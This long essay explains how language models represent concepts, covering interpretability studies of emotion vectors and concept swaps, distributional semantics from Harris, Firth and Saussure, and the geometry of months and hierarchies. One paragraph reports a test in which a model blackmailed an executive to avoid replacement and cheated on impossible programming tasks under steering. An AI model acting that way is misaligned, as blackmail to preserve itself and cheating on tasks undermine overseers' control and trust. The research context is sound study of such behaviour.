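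A network can represent three concepts with only two numbers. Let DOG be [1, 0], DEBT [−0.5, 0.87] and RAIN [−0.5, −0.87], three vectors spaced evenly around a circle. A dog detector that takes the dot product of the activations with [1, 0] gets 1 when the text is about a dog and −0.5 when it is about debt or rain, and the network can treat negative results as zero. The first number alone doesn't correspond to a single concept, because it changes for all three. The arrangement depends on the concepts rarely appearing together. If a text involves all three equally, their vectors add up to [0, 0] and the network can't detect any of them. With thousands of numbers, there is room for a great many directions that barely interfere with one another, and any one passage involves few of the concepts that a model needs.

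Researchers look for concepts as directions in a model's activation space rather than as single neurons. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from only a few of them. People then look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and try to name what those texts have in common.

Researchers won't always find a name for a feature. Training rewards a network for predicting the next token, and categories that people don't use can help with that. A model may need a unit for the fragment "aph" where the fragment is likely to continue a scholarly word, or for a mixture of layout and subject matter that marks a certain sort of web page. Methods that start from a human vocabulary are bound to miss such features. Sofroniew and colleagues began with a list of emotion words, and the other large Anthropic study of 2026 could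 detect only concepts that match a single token. Their results show that models contain some states that match human concepts, but not how many other states there are.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

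The vectors respond to more than emotion words. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose in the prompt from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Only someone who knows that 8,000 milligrams is dangerous would find the message frightening.

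The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's behavior. They asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. Helping to defraud elderly people scored 583, and being trusted with something important scored 2,465. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tested, the size of the effect was strongly correlated with how well each vector had predicted the original preferences (*r* = 0.85).

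Steering had larger effects in a test where an AI assistant learns that a company executive is about to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding a little of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. Steering towards desperation also made the model more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote.

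Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that these representations produce behaviour patterned on that of people with an emotion. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that the vectors change Claude's output without the wider shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals. This is a good reason to doubt that Claude has emotions, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has concepts of them, since a person can have the concept of grief without grieving.

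### Swapping France for China

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, went after concepts of every kind that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures what happens in the last layer when an activation in an earlier layer changes slightly:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *l* is the earlier layer, *t* is a position in the text, and *t*′ is that position or any later one. The average covers 1,000 texts. In a single text, a state connected with spiders might make the model write "eight" or "web", depending on the topic. Averaging leaves the word that the state tends to bring out across texts, which might be "spider". This gives each token in the vocabulary a vector.

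The researchers could then swap one concept for another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is not in the text. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activations contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. The model then answered 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

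The model seems to work out the animal first and its number of legs afterwards. Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, typically by about 17% of the network's depth. If the animal swap changed the answer only because the "spider" vector contains a bit of "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

A more demanding test checked whether the same swap worked across different questions. When the researchers replaced the vector for France with the one for China, the model answered prompts about the capital, language and continent of France with answers about China. They tried 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swapped-in concept determined the answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked most often for countries and least often for number words.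 Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its internal states for them don't align with the vectors for the number words.

The swaps left some behavior unchanged. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped the "Spanish" vector for "French". Asked for a well-known author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so the same state was present in both but affected the output of only one. Similarly, the model could continue a story in the past tense without the word "past" appearing in the lens, but the word did appear when the model had to say when the events took place. Grammatical number may well be similar, in which case a model could make verbs agree with a plural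 subject without being ready to describe that subject as plural.

Both studies come from Anthropic and concern its own models. Outsiders can't examine those models' weights, but they can apply the lens to open models. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an approximate and incomplete tool.

### When a detector becomes a concept

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features can serve as concepts. If a model uses one direction for the Golden Gate Bridge's name in various languages and for descriptions of its towers, it has connected different manifestations of a single thing. They call this conceptual understanding, and it is the first of their three tiers. The second is keeping track of facts about the world, and the third is finding a principle that connects the facts. They don't claim that models understand as people do, since models also rely on a variety of mechanisms working in parallel.

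A smoke alarm also responds to many manifestations of one thing, such as smoke from burnt toast or a burning sofa. It arguably meets all three conditions on representation: it carries information about smoke, that information makes it sound, and it is wrong when steam from the shower sets it off. Yet hardly anyone would say that it has the concept SMOKE. It can use its state only to make a noise, not to work out where the smoke is coming from or to consider what would happen if there were some.

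Claude's emotion vectors fall somewhere between detectors and concepts. When a text says that someone is not feeling an emotion, the vector for that emotion is active in the early layers and drops to almost nothing in the later ones. Anyone who thinks that Ana isn't afraid is using the concept AFRAID, so in the later layers the vector looks more like a detector for whether fear is present. Adding the "desperate" vector also makes the assistant act desperately, whereas a person can think about desperation and stay calm. On the other hand, if a text describes a calm friend and later refers to "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again, even though a plain detector would have only the pronoun to respond to.

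The vectors in the workspace study come closer to what a concept should be. The same state for France can lead to Paris, French or Europe, depending on the question. The model can also keep a concept active while writing unrelated text. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting, "orange" was the top word in the lens output halfway through the word "crookedly". This kind of evidence is much better for FRANCE than for SEVEN, so we should probably decide case by case whether a feature is a concept.

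Another of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps is evidence that a vector found through its effect on the word "France" is more than a readiness to write that word. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced those with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The state changed the answer even though the model never wrote the English word, so it isn't tied to writing that word. It could still be about words in general rather than about size.

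## How word statistics came to stand for meaning

The vectors in these experiments come from training on text, which directly shows only which words appear near each other. According to the *distributional hypothesis*, words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, and words with different meanings occur in different ones. Computational linguists rely on this hypothesis when they represent words as lists of numbers. They usually trace it to the 1950s linguists Zellig Harris, in the United States, and J. R. Firth, in Britain, who were both more cautious about it than the people who now cite them.

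### Oculists and eye-doctors

Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments. An environment is the set of other elements that occur with it in an actual utterance, each in its own position. In "The dog buried its bone", the environment of "buried" is "the dog" before it and "its bone" after it. The distribution of "buried" is this environment plus all the others in which people use the word.

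Harris wanted to describe a whole language in these terms, without appealing to meaning. For example, it's hard to tell from their meanings whether "persist" and "person" each have one meaningful part or two. But "per" also appears in "pertain", and "sist" in "consist" and "resist", while English has no such set of words for "person". So Harris divided "persist" and left "person" whole.

He did think that distribution could be a rough measure of differences in meaning. People use "oculist" and "eye-doctor" in almost the same environments, except in sentences that contain both, such as "An oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name". "Lawyer" shares only some of those environments. If we asked people to replace "oculist" in "I've had my eyes examined by the same oculist for twenty years", few would offer "lawyer". Harris concluded that the more two words differ in their environments,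 the more they differ in meaning. (He got the first pair from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who doubted that anyone could establish such a link.)

Harris claimed this as a correlation, not a definition of meaning. He wrote that we can't list everything a word occurs with, or fully define its meaning on the basis of such a list. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, repeat an example from his earlier work that shows one reason for caution. "Bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with someone from Poland, even though the neighbouring words are the same in both cases.

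### The company a word keeps

Firth wrote "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" in an essay in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957). The blog post *Back to Bacon* calls it the implicit slogan of language-model research. Firth's example was "ass", which habitually appears in phrases like "you silly ass" and "don't be such an ass". He called this habitual company *collocation*. "Cows" often appears with "milk" and "tigresses" doesn't, and this difference already separates the two words in meaning.

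For Firth, collocation was only one part of meaning. Another was the "context of situation": the people taking part, what they do, the objects around them and the effect of what they say. He also complained about colleagues who piled up trivialities in order to treat them statistically, although the field that now cites him relies on counting words. Brunila and LaViolette found that the papers that introduced vector models of meaning in the 1990s generally cited neither him nor Harris. Citations to the two linguists multiplied after 2013, which suggests that engineers adopted them as predecessors partly after the methods had been developed.

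Firth and Harris were also interested in different relations between words. Firth looked at words that often appear together, such as "cow" and "milk", while Harris looked at words that appear in the same contexts, such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor", even if they seldom appear together.

### Saussure's coins

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had distinguished two similar relations decades earlier. His *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), which his colleagues compiled after his death, describes how a word relates to the words before and after it in a sentence, and how it relates to absent words that it calls to mind. The French word for "teaching", for example, calls to mind the words for "education" and "apprenticeship". Harris credited the book with helping to clarify how to study a language's structure apart from its history.

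Saussure's idea of *value* comes closest to the distributional view. To know what a five-franc coin is worth, we have to know how much bread it buys and how it compares with other coins, such as a one-franc piece. Similarly, a word has a signification, the idea we can exchange it for, and a value, which depends on the other words in the language. French "mouton" can have the same signification as English "sheep", but not the same value, because English has the separate word "mutton" for the meat. If "mutton" disappeared from English, people would probably use "sheep" for the meat too, and the value of "sheep" would change even though nobody had redefined it.

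Saussure wrote that in language there are only differences "without positive terms". He meant this of sounds and ideas taken separately, and he considered the pairing of a sound with an idea to be something positive. A model that learns only from text can compare words with other words, but it is never shown the ideas they are paired with.

### Counting by hand

We can build a small distributional model from an invented table in Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*. Each number is how often the word on the left occurs near the word at the top:

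| | paws | bark | wing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| dog | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| cat | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| bird | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Anyone who builds such a table has to decide what "near" means, for instance within five words on either side. Each cell then records how often two words appear near each other, which was Firth's interest. Harris was interested in how much two words' neighbors overlap, which can be seen by comparing their rows.

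Each row is a vector, and the usual way to compare two vectors is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For dog and cat, *a*·*b* is 50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 2,714. The lengths are about 91.9 and 48.2, so the cosine is about 0.61. For dog and bird it is 0.21, and for cat and bird it is 0.06. Because counts can't be negative, the cosine ranges from 0 for words that share no neighbours to 1 for words that have the same neighbours in the same proportions. Doubling the amount of text about dogs would double the numbers in the first row but leave the cosines unchanged.

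The model correctly represents dogs as more like cats than either is like birds. The "bark" column also helps distinguish dogs from cats, because cats don't bark. But that column contributes 770 of the 911 points in the product for dog and bird, and some of the ten times that "bird" occurred near "bark" may well have been about trees. The table counts spellings, so the noise and the tree's covering are counted in the same column.

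The result also depends heavily on which columns we include. Without "bark", the cosine for dog and cat rises to 0.9998, which makes the two words almost indistinguishable. A real model has thousands of columns, so it is less sensitive to any one of them. Even then, a cosine of 0.61 doesn't show whether two words are synonyms, opposites or members of the same category, since opposites like "hot" and "cold" have many of the same neighbours. The table also ignores word order, though Harris had included position in his definition.

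### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose we add a column for "the", which occurs 2,000 times near each animal. The cosine for every pair is now above 0.998, and the closest pair is cat and bird. "The" is so common that its counts outweigh all the others, though its counts hardly help to tell one noun from another.

*Pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, corrects for this. It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

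PMI(*i*, *j*) = log [*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))]

*P*(*i*, *j*) is the share of all counted pairs that consist of *i* and *j*, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are the shares that include each word. The enlarged table contains 6,241 pairs, of which 50, or 0.80%, are "dog" with "paws". "Dog" is in 34.1% of the pairs and "paws" in 1.57%, so if the two were independent, we would expect them together in about 0.54%. The ratio is about 1.49, and its base-2 logarithm, the PMI, is 0.58. For "dog" and "the", the ratio is 0.98 and the PMI is −0.03. "Paws" therefore has a higher PMI with "dog" than "the" does, even though "dog" is paired with "the" 2,000 times and with "paws" only 50.

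Researchers usually replace negative values with zero, partly because two words that never occur together, such as "bird" and "paws", would otherwise get a value of minus infinity. With this change, the cosine for dog and cat is 0.40 and the other two are nearly zero, so dog and cat are again the most similar pair.

PMI has the opposite weakness to raw counts because it exaggerates rare coincidences. If two words each occur once in a million pairs and always occur together, the ratio is a million and the PMI is about 20. Researchers therefore often leave out very rare words or reduce their scores. The average PMI over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information that measures how much knowing an internal state reduces uncertainty about something else. Brunila and LaViolette suggest that Firth's description of collocation as "mutual expectancy" could be read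 in a similar way, though Firth also drew on Alfred North Whitehead's philosophy, which has no counterpart in the formula.

### Predicting instead of counting

Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2013, learns vectors without building a table, by training a small neural network to predict words. One version predicts a missing word from the words around it, and another, called skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle. In an example from Grindrod and colleagues, the network has an input for each of 10,000 words and a middle layer of 300 units. Each word has 300 weights connecting it to that layer, and after training those weights are its vector.

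A common way of training skip-gram shows its connection to PMI. The network is trained to distinguish real pairs of words from the corpus from fake pairs, whose second word was drawn at random. For each real pair, training includes *k* fakes. Every word has two vectors, *w* for when it comes first in the pair and *c* for when it comes second, and *w*·*c* is the network's estimate of the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real.

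In a corpus with *N* pairs, a given pair occurs *N* × *P*(*i*, *j*) times as a real one. If the random draw follows the words' frequencies, the same pair turns up about *k* × *N* × *P*(*i*) × *P*(*j*) times as a fake. The best estimate of the odds is the first number divided by the second. Taking logarithms gives

*w*·*c* = PMI(*i*, *j*) − log *k*

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg published this result in 2014. The network does best at its task when it reproduces the PMI table, shifted by a constant, even though it never calculates PMI.

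In practice it can only come close. A table for 10,000 words has 100 million cells, while two vectors of 300 numbers for each word make only 6 million numbers. Approximating a large table by multiplying two much thinner ones is called *factorising* it. Having fewer numbers than cells is useful because it pushes words with similar rows towards similar vectors. If "oculist" never appears near "squint" in the corpus but "eye-doctor" often does, the network may still give "oculist" and "squint" a fairly high score. The match is also inexact because word2vec adjusts the frequencies from which it draws the fakes.

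In this case, prediction and counting use the same information and produce nearly the same result. So although prediction sounds more like understanding, the fact that a network learned by prediction isn't evidence that it learned more than a table could hold.

The columns of the count table have names, but nobody can look at the 300 numbers and find the one for paws. If we rotated all the vectors together, every number would change and every cosine would stay the same. Only the relations between the vectors matter, which is a fairly literal version of Saussure's differences without positive terms. (It also raises the question of whether changing one word's meaning would change all the others, a standard worry about *meaning holism*.)

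### A vector for each occurrence

Word2vec's vectors are *static*, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. The vector for "bark" therefore combines the sound a dog makes with the covering of a tree. A transformer also starts from a static embedding, but attention then changes it to suit the sentence.

In a simplified example, each word's vector has only two numbers, the first for sounds and the second for plants. "Bark" starts at [0.5, 0.5], "dog" at [1, 0] and "tree" at [0, 1]. In "the dog's bark", an attention head might add half of the "dog" vector to "bark", giving [1, 0.5]. In "the tree's bark", it might add half of the "tree" vector, giving [0.5, 1]. Later layers can then treat the two uses of "bark" differently.

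The result is a *contextual* embedding, which belongs to one occurrence of a word. *Modelling Language* (Grindrod, 2024) cites evidence that these embeddings capture more than topic. Nair and colleagues found in 2020 that the distance between the embeddings of a word's different senses predicts well how closely related people judge those senses to be. In the same year, Manning and colleagues used a sentence's contextual embeddings to recover the grammatical links between its words, which couldn't be done with a table that ignored word order.

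Attention also works over much longer stretches of text. Word2vec uses a few neighbouring words, while GPT-3, from 2020, could process 2,048 tokens. Harris would have approved of the wider range, because he considered a whole connected discourse the fullest environment for studying distribution. But he wanted the result to be a short, ordered set of statements about classes of words, and he saw little interest in directly listing how often everything occurs with everything else. GPT-3's billions of weights are not such a list, but he would not have recognised them as a grammar either.

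### After post-training

Grindrod and colleagues argue that large language models are still distributional at their core, because even with attention they are built on the idea that a vector can capture how a word is distributed across a large corpus. They add in a note that further training, often on human feedback, departs from this approach.

Some of that further training fits easily into the distributional picture. When developers train a model on good sample answers, it still learns from text, but somebody chose that text. Asking people for judgments also has precedent in the tradition. Harris had speakers complete sentences and replace words, because waiting for the right sentence to turn up in a corpus would have taken too long.

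But Harris questioned speakers to learn what they would naturally say, while someone who ranks a chatbot's answers judges which one is better. Suppose the corpus often describes bats as blind, but raters consistently prefer answers saying that bats can see. The model may then learn to favour an answer that is less common in the corpus, because people checked the claim or already knew the facts. In this case, and when developers reward a model for writing code that passes a test, what the model learns depends on something other than which words occur together in existing text.

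So it seems fair to call a base model distributional in Harris's sense, and a chat assistant a distributional model that developers have modified using other information. By Firth's broader standard, the modification might even be a small improvement, because a rating records the effect of some words on a person, and Firth counted such effects as part of the context of situation. But a rating captures very little of that context, since the rater often sees only text on a screen.

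## Whether the training corpus fixes a model's concepts

A base model learns only from text, so it is natural to say that its training corpus fixes its concepts. "Fixes" can mean several things here, and evidence that strongly supports the claim in one sense may barely support it in another.

### Causing, determining, constituting

The most modest claim is that the statistics of the corpus *cause* a model's concepts. If people had written about January differently, training would have given the model a different concept of January, or none at all. Similarly, growing up in Lyon causes people to speak French, but only together with other causes, such as being able to hear.

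A stronger claim is that the statistics *determine* the concepts, so that two models can't differ in their concepts unless their training texts differ statistically. Philosophers call this *supervenience*. Different texts could still produce the same concepts, just as two classes with different exam marks can have the same average even though the marks determine the average.

The strongest claim is that the statistics *constitute* the concepts. On this view, having the concept JANUARY is nothing more than having a state that stands in certain statistical relations to other states, just as being an aunt is nothing more than standing in certain family relations. Sahlgren (2008) comes close to this when he argues that, given the assumptions of the distributional approach, its representations are "full-blown accounts of linguistic meaning". But his claim is conditional, and an account of meaning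 isn't the same thing as meaning.

Linguists draw a similar distinction between weak and strong versions of the distributional hypothesis, which they credit to Lenci's *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (2008). Baroni and Boleda's *Distributional Semantics* summarises the weak version as a quantitative method for analysing meaning and building resources such as dictionaries, and the strong version as a hypothesis about the form and origin of semantic representations in the mind. The weak version doesn't require the corpus to fix anything, just as tree rings can show a tree's age without causing it. The strong version makes a causal claim about where representations come from, but it doesn't say that they consist only of statistics.

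The causal claim is bold when applied to people, because they can also learn from seeing snow and feeling cold. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Distributional Semantics*, the success of distributional models suggests that we learn a significant part of what we know about meaning from how words occur together. For a model that learns only from text, the causal claim is close to a truism, so only the other two claims are worth arguing about.

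The claims that text statistics cause, determine or constitute a model's concepts need different evidence. To test whether statistics cause a concept, we would change the text, retrain the model and see what happens to the concept. To test whether they determine it, we would keep the text the same and change everything else. Neither kind of experiment could establish that statistics constitute the concept, because even two things that match perfectly may not be the same thing. To test that claim, we have to look for cases in which the statistical relations are present but the concept is missing.

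One such case seems to be a file containing only a table of how often words occur together in Wikipedia. "January" stands in all the right relations in that file, but the file can't sort anything or draw any inference, and nothing in it uses the entries, so it has no concepts on either the ability view or the representational view. A defender of constitution could reply that a system must also use the relations in the right way. That reply is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the relations alone constitute the concept.

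### Why the months form a circle

The best evidence that the training corpus fixes a model's concepts comes from the way models represent months. In several language models, the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this circle from the way months occur together in text.

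They started from a table with a row and a column for each of the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For words *i* and *j*, the entry is

*M*(*i*, *j*) = [*P*(*i*, *j*) − *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)] / ½[*P*(*i*, *j*) + *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)]

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is how often the two occur within 16 words of each other, as a share of all pairs, with closer pairs counting for more. The entry is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. For pairs near chance it is almost the same as pointwise mutual information (with natural logarithms), but it can't run off to minus infinity.

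The next step uses the table's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that keeps its proportions when we multiply it by the table. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its *eigenvalue*. We can rebuild the whole table by adding up contributions from its eigenvectors, and those with the largest eigenvalues contribute most. Earlier work by Karkada and others had shown that word2vec approximately learns these leading eigenvectors. If φ is one of them and λ its eigenvalue, one of the numbers in word *i*'s vector is

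*w*(*i*) = φ(*i*) × √|λ|

and each of the other leading eigenvectors supplies another number.

Karkada and colleagues then assumed that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March should have the same entry as July and September. Wikipedia's counts come close to this. The assumption is enough to work out the eigenvectors, as a made-up table with four months shows:

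| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| April | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| July | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| October | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. If we use the first list for each month's horizontal position and the second for its vertical position, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), so the four months lie on a circle in calendar order.

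The table has two more eigenvectors. One is (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives every month the same number and so doesn't separate them. The other is (1, −1, 1, −1), whose eigenvalue is only 0.3. The circle is the main pattern because months three apart occur together more often than months six apart. If we swapped the 0.4s and the 0.1s, (1, −1, 1, −1) would have a larger eigenvalue than the circle, and the main pattern would be a zigzag. The circle therefore depends on how often months occur together in the text, which must depend only on the distance between them and be higher for nearby months.

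With all twelve months, the eigenvectors are waves, cos(2π*nm*/12) and sin(2π*nm*/12), where *m* is the number of the month and *n* is how many times the wave repeats in a year. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the distance between months, so the contribution of the *n*th wave is proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²*n*²), where σ is larger when co-occurrence falls off more slowly. The once-a-year wave contributes most and makes the circle. The twice-a-year wave bends the circle, so that in three dimensions the months lie along a curve shaped like the edge of a Pringle.

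The months had this shape both in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The same reasoning correctly predicts an open curve for the years 1700 to 2020, since time doesn't wrap around, and slowly varying patterns across the map for the US states. The proof covers only word vectors, and the researchers had to estimate σ from the counts. They predicted the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but typically not the absolute sizes. Still, researchers rarely calculate the shape of a group of concepts from the text, and doing so gives a much better reason to believe that the corpus fixes a model's concepts than a general feeling that the concepts came from somewhere.

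### Keeping the months apart

If we remove every sentence that mentions two months, it seems that the circle should disappear, because the calculation used only how often months occur with other months. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues had done something similar with analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". They removed every sentence that contained a relevant pair, such as "king" and "queen", and the vectors still completed the analogies.

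Karkada and colleagues edited the table by setting the entry for each pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers per word. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (The researchers left May out when working out the axes because "may" is also a verb.) The products of the new vectors came close to the original entries that the researchers had replaced with zero.

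The information had survived in the rest of the table. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". Suppose that "ski" has an entry of 1 with January, −1 with July and 0 with the other two months in the small table, and that "blossom" has 1 with April, −1 with October and 0 with the others. If we describe each month only by these two words, January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1). This gives the same circle without using the entries for pairs of months. The edit removed the information about which months occur together, the kind of relation that interested Firth, but kept the information about which months occur with the same other words, the kind that interested Harris.

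Karkada and colleagues explain the pattern with a hidden variable, the time of year a passage is about. Suppose that half of all passages are about winter and half about summer. "December" appears at 1.5 times its usual rate in winter passages and 0.5 times in summer ones, while "ski" appears at 1.8 times its usual rate in winter passages and 0.2 times in summer ones. If the words are otherwise independent, they occur together at (1.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)/2 = 1.4 times the chance rate. The figure for "ski" and "August" is 0.6. Every seasonal word contributes to the same pattern, so the pattern has a large eigenvalue. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries.

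With the month pairs deleted, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by a method that already used the order of the months, which might seem to make the test circular. But the error also fell, more slowly, as they added words chosen at random.

The relations that shape JANUARY involve the whole vocabulary, not just the names of other months. Filtering out every sentence that mentions two months would therefore probably not stop a model from learning the calendar. But the test changed a table of counts after the counting was done, and nobody retrained a large language model on the filtered text. Removing whole sentences would also remove whatever they say about skiing, which makes me less sure that the model would still learn the calendar.

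### From organisms down to daisies

Months are unusual in being evenly spaced around a loop. Many concepts instead belong to hierarchies, such as the one from organism to animal to bird to owl. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied the same method to such hierarchies, using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into categories and subcategories.

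They measured the distance between two words as the number of steps between them in WordNet's tree. In Wikipedia, the average entry *M* falls with this distance, *d*, roughly as

*f*(*d*) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235*d*)

which gives about 0.57 for words one step apart, 0.17 for two steps and 0.01 for four. Take "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart through "animal", and "flower" and "tree", which are two steps apart through "plant". Any animal here is four steps from any plant. For these four words, the list (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, has an eigenvalue of about 2.11. The list (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates birds from fish, has one of about 1.80. The broad division therefore comes first and the finer one later. Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for any tree with regular branching, as long as co-occurrence keeps falling with distance.

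To test the prediction, they selected 11,735 pairs of a word and one of its senses and drew trees of 15 words from them. In WordNet, 21 starting words, such as "organism" and "cognition", had enough words beneath them for such a tree, and the researchers sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. They compared the predicted leading eigenvectors with the ones they found. The match was clearly better than when they shuffled the words, both for vectors from Wikipedia and for Gemma 2B's *unembeddings*, the vectors it uses to turn its last layer into token probabilities. With trees of seven words, 144 starting words qualified, and for most of them the match was also better than in a stricter test that shuffled words only within each tree.

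The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model. This may be because the test gave the models a single word, such as "Animal", with no sentence around it. Or simple word statistics may shape the vectors at a model's input and output more than the states it computes with in between. Since those states are the better candidates for concepts, the result for hierarchies supports determination less than the result for months does.

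Nava and Wyart also looked at a pattern that Kiho Park and colleagues had found in language models. If we subtract the vector for "animal" from the vector for "bird", the difference is nearly at right angles to "animal". Park's group explained this by what it would be good for: a model could then switch from birds to fish without disturbing the fact that it was dealing with an animal. Nava and Wyart got approximately the same right angles from vectors that they built from the formula for *f*(*d*) alone. So the right angles are weak evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. (They are also no evidence that it lacks one, since a network can make use of a pattern whatever produced it.)

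### The same text, different models

These results show that text with certain statistics tends to produce certain shapes. The statistics determine the shapes only if nothing else makes a difference, and whether that is so depends on what we count as statistics. A corpus of "dogs chase cats" and a corpus of "cats chase dogs" have the same table of pairs if the table ignores order, but a transformer trained on the first would predict different sentences from one trained on the second. So a table of pairs can't determine everything a language model learns. We could also include word order and longer patterns, but then the statistics would be more or less the corpus itself.

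Word2vec can learn different vectors from the same corpus. It gives each word two vectors, and training constrains only the products of first vectors with second ones. If we multiply the first number in every first vector by 10 and divide the first number in every second vector by 10, the products and predictions stay the same, but the circle of months becomes a long thin ellipse. Karkada and colleagues ruled this out by assuming a particular relation between the two sets of vectors at the start of training, which training then preserves, so the circle depends on the starting values as well as the text.

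The size of the vectors also matters. Karkada and colleagues found that word vectors with fewer dimensions reflected the geography of the US states more faithfully, because they left out more of the noise. The tokenizer matters too. Gemma 2 2B reads years one digit at a time, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another, presumably just because the years end in the same digits. The Wikipedia model treated each year as a single word. Among the states, the strongest pattern in Gemma's activations separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest. Gemma and the Wikipedia model learned from different text, so this isn't a clean comparison, but nothing about the states themselves would produce that grouping.

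Someone who thinks the corpus fixes a model's concepts can reply that these are differences in how a model stores a concept, not in which concept it is. Peacocke's view allows this, because it holds that one concept can have different mental representations in different people. The reply is fair for the stretched circle, since the two models make identical predictions.

Random details of training can change which inferences a model draws, and such differences are hard to explain as differences in how models store the same concepts. In 2020, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took the pretrained model BERT and trained 100 copies of it on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting values of one added layer. On new examples of the familiar kind, all of them scored between 83.6%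 and 84.8%. The researchers also tested whether the copies recognized that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On questions of this type, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies may still have shared the concept VISIT from pretraining and differed in how they used it on this task. But on the view that having a concept is having an ability, a difference that large looks like a difference in how well they grasped the concept.

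The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*, which Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed in 2025, concerns differences between models that don't show in their output. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Others were trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures. The drawings were nearly identical, but changing one weight in a bred network could open the skull's mouth without changing the rest, while similar changes in a trained network mostly smeared the picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often splits one concept into unconnected pieces and mixes separate concepts together.

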